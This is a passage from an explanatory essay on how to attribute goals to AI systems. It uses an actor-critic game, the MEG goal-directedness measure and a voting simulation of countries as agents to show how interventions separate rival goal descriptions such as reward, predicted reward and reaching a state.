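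Other differences between goals stay hidden only because the game is so simple. One system might maximise reward and another the square root of reward. As long as rewards are 0 or 1, the two quantities are equal. But if both systems can choose between a certain reward of 4 and an even chance of 9 or nothing, the first gambles, because the gamble averages 4.5. The second takes the certain reward, because the square root of 4 is 2, while the square root of the gamble's reward averages only 1.5.

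Several more specific goals also predict action 1 in the original game. The table shows the action each goal predicts after various changes. In the last column, someone has fixed the critic's entries at 0.95 for action 0 and 0.5 for action 1.

| Goal | Original game | State probabilities swapped | Reward probabilities swapped | Critic fixed at 0.95 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
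| Reach state 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Get reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Get the highest predicted reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *What the pair does* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each experiment rules out one more goal. Someone who observes only the original game has no behavioural evidence for preferring one of these goals over another. An experimenter who can change how actions lead to states, but not how states lead to reward, can't tell whether the pair's goal is reward or state 1.

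### Reward or predicted reward

The last two goals agree whenever the critic is exact, and usually when it is roughly right. The expected rewards of the two actions are 0.27 and 0.76, so action 1 scores higher under both goals as long as each of the critic's entries is wrong by less than 0.245, half the difference between those rewards. Good results from an ordinary training run are therefore almost no evidence for one goal over the other.

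To distinguish these goals, an experimenter has to make the critic rank the actions in the wrong order. The experimenter can overwrite the critic's table, or change the reward probabilities while preventing the critic from updating. If the critic is a large network, the experimenter can also look for situations so unlike its training that its predictions fail. That requires an independent measure of the actual rewards to show which predictions are wrong.

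The answer also depends on how long the disturbance lasts. Suppose someone overwrites the critic's entries once, with 0.95 for action 0 and 0.5 for action 1, and then lets the critic learn with a step size of 0.2. The actor takes action 0, and the entry for that action falls to about 0.49 on average after five rounds. The actor then goes back to action 1. "Maximises predicted reward" describes the choices better during those few rounds, but "maximises reward" is a good summary over a thousand rounds. If the critic's table stays fixed instead, the actor keeps taking action 0.

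A defender of the reward description could object that an agent seeking reward would also take action 0 if it had false beliefs. Overwriting the table can't settle this, because an agent that trusts a wrong prediction and an agent that wants a high prediction would make the same choice. A further experiment could add a third action that earns no reward and sets every entry in the table to 1. A system trying to bring about high predictions would take this action. The ordinary actor would not, because it compares the current entries, and an exact critic gives this action an entry of 0.

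The pair "maximises predicted reward" only in the sense that it follows its current predictions, much as people do when they choose a restaurant. This is compatible with pursuing reward, but the pair still differs from a person. Someone who suspected that their restaurant guide was out of date might buy a new one. The actor in the game cannot represent that its table might be wrong, so it would buy a correction only if that action already had the highest entry in the table.

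### The choice of variables

An experimenter can rule out a goal only by changing something the goal depends on, and the model has to include that thing. If the model leaves out a utility, the procedure that Kenton and colleagues propose labels the variables that directly affect that utility as utilities instead. If the model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions.

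Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines the finished thermometer, which determines whether the readings are correct. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the correctness of the readings, the designer seems to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake. They find all three descriptions reasonable.

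The same thing happens in the one-step game if we include only the action and the state. The policy responds when someone changes how actions lead to states, and it stops responding if actions no longer affect the state. The state affects nothing else in this model, so the procedure labels it as the utility. The system's goal then appears to be reaching state 1, although it would appear to be reward if the model also included reward.

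*Agency is frame-dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) both state the general claim in their titles. If the second title is literally true, there may be no fact about whether an actor-critic system maximises reward, only different ways of looking at it.

The choice of frame determines which questions we can ask, but not what happens in an experiment. When the reward probabilities are swapped, the system switches to action 0, whereas someone who thinks it wants state 1 should expect it to keep taking action 1. Similarly, Dennett holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether its predictions succeed.

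When two models make the same predictions, the choice between them depends on the modeller's purpose. This applies to the one-agent and two-agent models as long as nobody disturbs the critic. Kenton and colleagues advise that a model should include the aspects of the environment that matter to the modeller. They also advise that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another.

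### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

Another response to the rival goals is to ask how well each one predicts behaviour. Orseau and colleagues (2018) used Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses, that a system is an agent with some goal and that it is a device, and gave simpler goals a higher prior probability. Kenton and colleagues object that this works badly when there are very few possible behaviours. "Always take action 1" is already about as short as a description can be, so adding a goal cannot shorten it. Such a method would therefore give little reason to call the one-step system, in its original setting, an agent rather than a device.

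*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a policy π by assuming that it pursues a utility U than by guessing at random:

MEG = max over p of the average under π of Σ [ln p(decision | what the agent observes) − ln(1/n)]

The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and n is the number of options at each one. The candidate policies p are those that are as random as possible for a given level of expected utility. In a single decision, each candidate chooses an action with a probability proportional to

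e^(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β measures how strongly the agent pursues the utility. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes almost certain to choose the best action. When β is negative, it favours worse actions. The score is the result for the β that best predicts the policy.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time, which gives it a score of 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

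The one-step system always takes action 1, so it also scores 0.69 relative to reward. If the actor had a bonus for randomness and took action 1 only 92% of the time, the system would score about 0.41. A constant utility scores 0 because it makes no action more likely than another. The measure therefore penalises empty goals, unlike Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of an agent.

But it doesn't distinguish between the other goals. Because there are only two actions and nothing to observe, any utility that favours one action can match the policy perfectly with a suitable β. Reward, predicted reward, state 1 and even *avoiding* reward all score 0.69. As a possible fix for the last of these, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative when the policy does worse than random. This would also separate reward from predicted reward when the critic's table is wrong. If the entries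 were fixed at 0.95 and 0.5, the system would score −0.69 for reward and 0.69 for predicted reward.

The scores also change if the actor can observe something. Suppose a light is green or red equally often, and its colour shows which state is more likely to give a reward. The actor takes action 1 on green and action 0 on red.

| Goal | Score with no light | Score with the light |
|---|---|---|
| Get reward | 0.69 | 0.69 |
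| Avoid reward | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reach state 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Constant utility | 0 | 0 |

The goal of reaching state 1 predicts the same action for both colours, so its predictions are now no better than guessing. Like swapping the reward probabilities, adding the light means that the goals can predict different actions.

Without the light, more data would not have helped. A theorem in the paper shows that if intermediate variables account for the whole connection between a decision and a target, the behaviour must look at least as directed towards those variables as towards the target. In the original game, the action is related to the reward only through the state, so the measure can never be higher for the reward than for the state. The light removes this obstacle because it is related to both the action and the reward, even once we know the state.

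An experiment in the same paper shows how a narrower goal can fit a policy better than the official one. An agent had to cross a small grid with a cliff along one edge and reach a goal square, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. The researchers enlarged the goal in stages and computed the optimal policy for the official reward each time. The policy's score relative to that reward fell from 37.8 to between 16.8 and 21.4. When they instead used a neural network to find the utility that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted it better.

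The measure has limits that matter for trained systems. It depends on which variables the researcher includes, and any policy that isn't random gets the maximum score relative to its own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. The score also applies only to the situations where someone measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. The paper suggests that measuring behaviour after interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to distinguish true goals from goals that only happen to fit the behaviour.

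### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tested their own approach on a simulated group much larger than an actor and a critic. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. If country c pollutes by q and the world total is Q, a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

Citizens like some pollution in their own country, presumably for the sake of production, but they like it less as it increases. They dislike pollution worldwide. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, lowers the value of a for individual citizens by up to 0.1, from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65.

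The simple model replaces the citizens with five agents, one per country. Each has a utility of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. If every country plays a best response, it pollutes by

q = α/2 − δQ

where α = A/B and δ = D/B. The researchers estimated each δ from how the country reacted when only the citizens of other countries were affected, except under the third voting rule below, where they used an average over the citizens. They then trained a neural network to translate interventions on citizens into the five values of α. After 1,000 training examples, they tested it on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

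| Voting rule | Error of the model with five agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form, so each country is exactly an agent of the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from training the network. Under the median vote, a country isn't guaranteed to be such an agent, which makes the small error there more interesting.

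Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen, the dictator, decides for the whole country. The model with five agents does worse than predicting no change. One citizen's preferred ratio of a to b can be more than three times another's, so the outcome depends much more on who the dictator is than on a modest tax. In any single draw, each country behaves exactly like an agent, its dictator, but the experiment shows that no fixed utility predicts the country well from one draw to the next.

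The comparison is a less demanding test than it appears from the percentages, because we can reproduce any set of pollution levels by setting α = 2(q + δQ) for each country. For example, if a country's pollution is q = 3, the world total is Q = 10 and δ = 0.05, then α = 7 gives α/2 − δQ = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore fit any voting rule with predictable results, whether or not the countries were pursuing a goal. The small error for the median vote shows that the outcome is predictable from the interventions. To show that the assumption of five agents helps, one would also have to compare the model with a network that predicts pollution directly.

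### How much freedom the translation allows

This weakness arises because Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately let the modeller choose how to translate interventions. A critic could object that almost anything then counts as an abstraction of almost anything else.

The objection is correct for ordinary abstractions. Suppose an actor has a frozen policy that always chooses action 1. If the modeller's translation covers no interventions, the two models only have to agree about the unmodified game, so the single agent that maximises reward is an abstraction of the frozen actor. This is still true if the translation also covers changes to the reward probabilities that leave state 1 the better state. The modeller can therefore describe a fixed rule as a reward maximiser by omitting every intervention under which the actor would fail to maximise reward.

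A *strong* abstraction prevents this, because every possible setting in the simple model needs a counterpart in the detailed one. In the one-step game, this requirement leaves the modeller hardly any freedom, provided that each value of the action, state and reward translates into itself. If someone forces the actor to take action 0, the probability of state 1 must be the same in both models, which fixes the translation of the state rule for action 0. Forcing action 1 fixes the rest of the state rule's translation. Making each state certain in turn fixes the translation of the reward rule in the same way. The modeller can still leave out the critic, but cannot misrepresent what the remaining changes do.

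In larger systems, the translation can more easily hide the simple model's errors, because one variable in that model may summarise thousands of others. In the voting experiment, the network received the interventions on all 1,000 citizens and produced all five values of α together, so it could make one country's apparent preferences depend on a tax in another country. A stricter test would allow each α to depend only on the country's own citizens. The exact translation for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule meets this condition, because α is the sum of those citizens' a values divided by the sum of their b values. Under the stricter test, the simple model would have to predict a country's reaction to foreign taxes from its utility and the world total, and a wrong prediction would count against treating the country as an agent.

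### Representations and motives

None of these tests depends on what happens inside the system, whereas List and Pettit's account of group agents requires representations, motives and a capacity to process both. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast their "black-box" approach with the richer notions of collective agency common in philosophy, some of which require a group's members to model one another's minds.

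A system can satisfy either approach without satisfying the other. For example, engineers could work out the better action in advance for every combination of state and reward probabilities, with the probabilities rounded to the nearest percent, and store the answers in a machine. The table would have about 100 million entries, and the machine would need the current probabilities as input. Apart from rounding errors, its choices would match those of the single agent that maximises reward, so it would do well on the behavioural test. But it would contain no predictions of reward, and it is doubtful that a list of stored answers includes a motive.

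An actor with a frozen critic is the opposite case. The table still represents how much reward each action is supposed to bring, and the actor still reads it and tends to choose the action with the higher entry. On a generous reading of List and Pettit's conditions, this is an agent with an outdated belief about reward. But after the reward probabilities are swapped, it keeps choosing the worse action, so it is no longer a best-response agent relative to reward.

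Someone who thinks that goals require representations would also read Proposition 17 differently. The single-agent model is simpler because it leaves out the critic, but the critic is the part of the system that most clearly represents reward. They would want to put the critic back before deciding whether the system has reward as its goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Its score could use utilities that depend on a network's internal states as well as on events in the environment. A researcher could then measure whether the reward an actor receives or an internal signal that stands for reward better predicts its choices, and repeat the measurement in situations where the reward and the signal differ.
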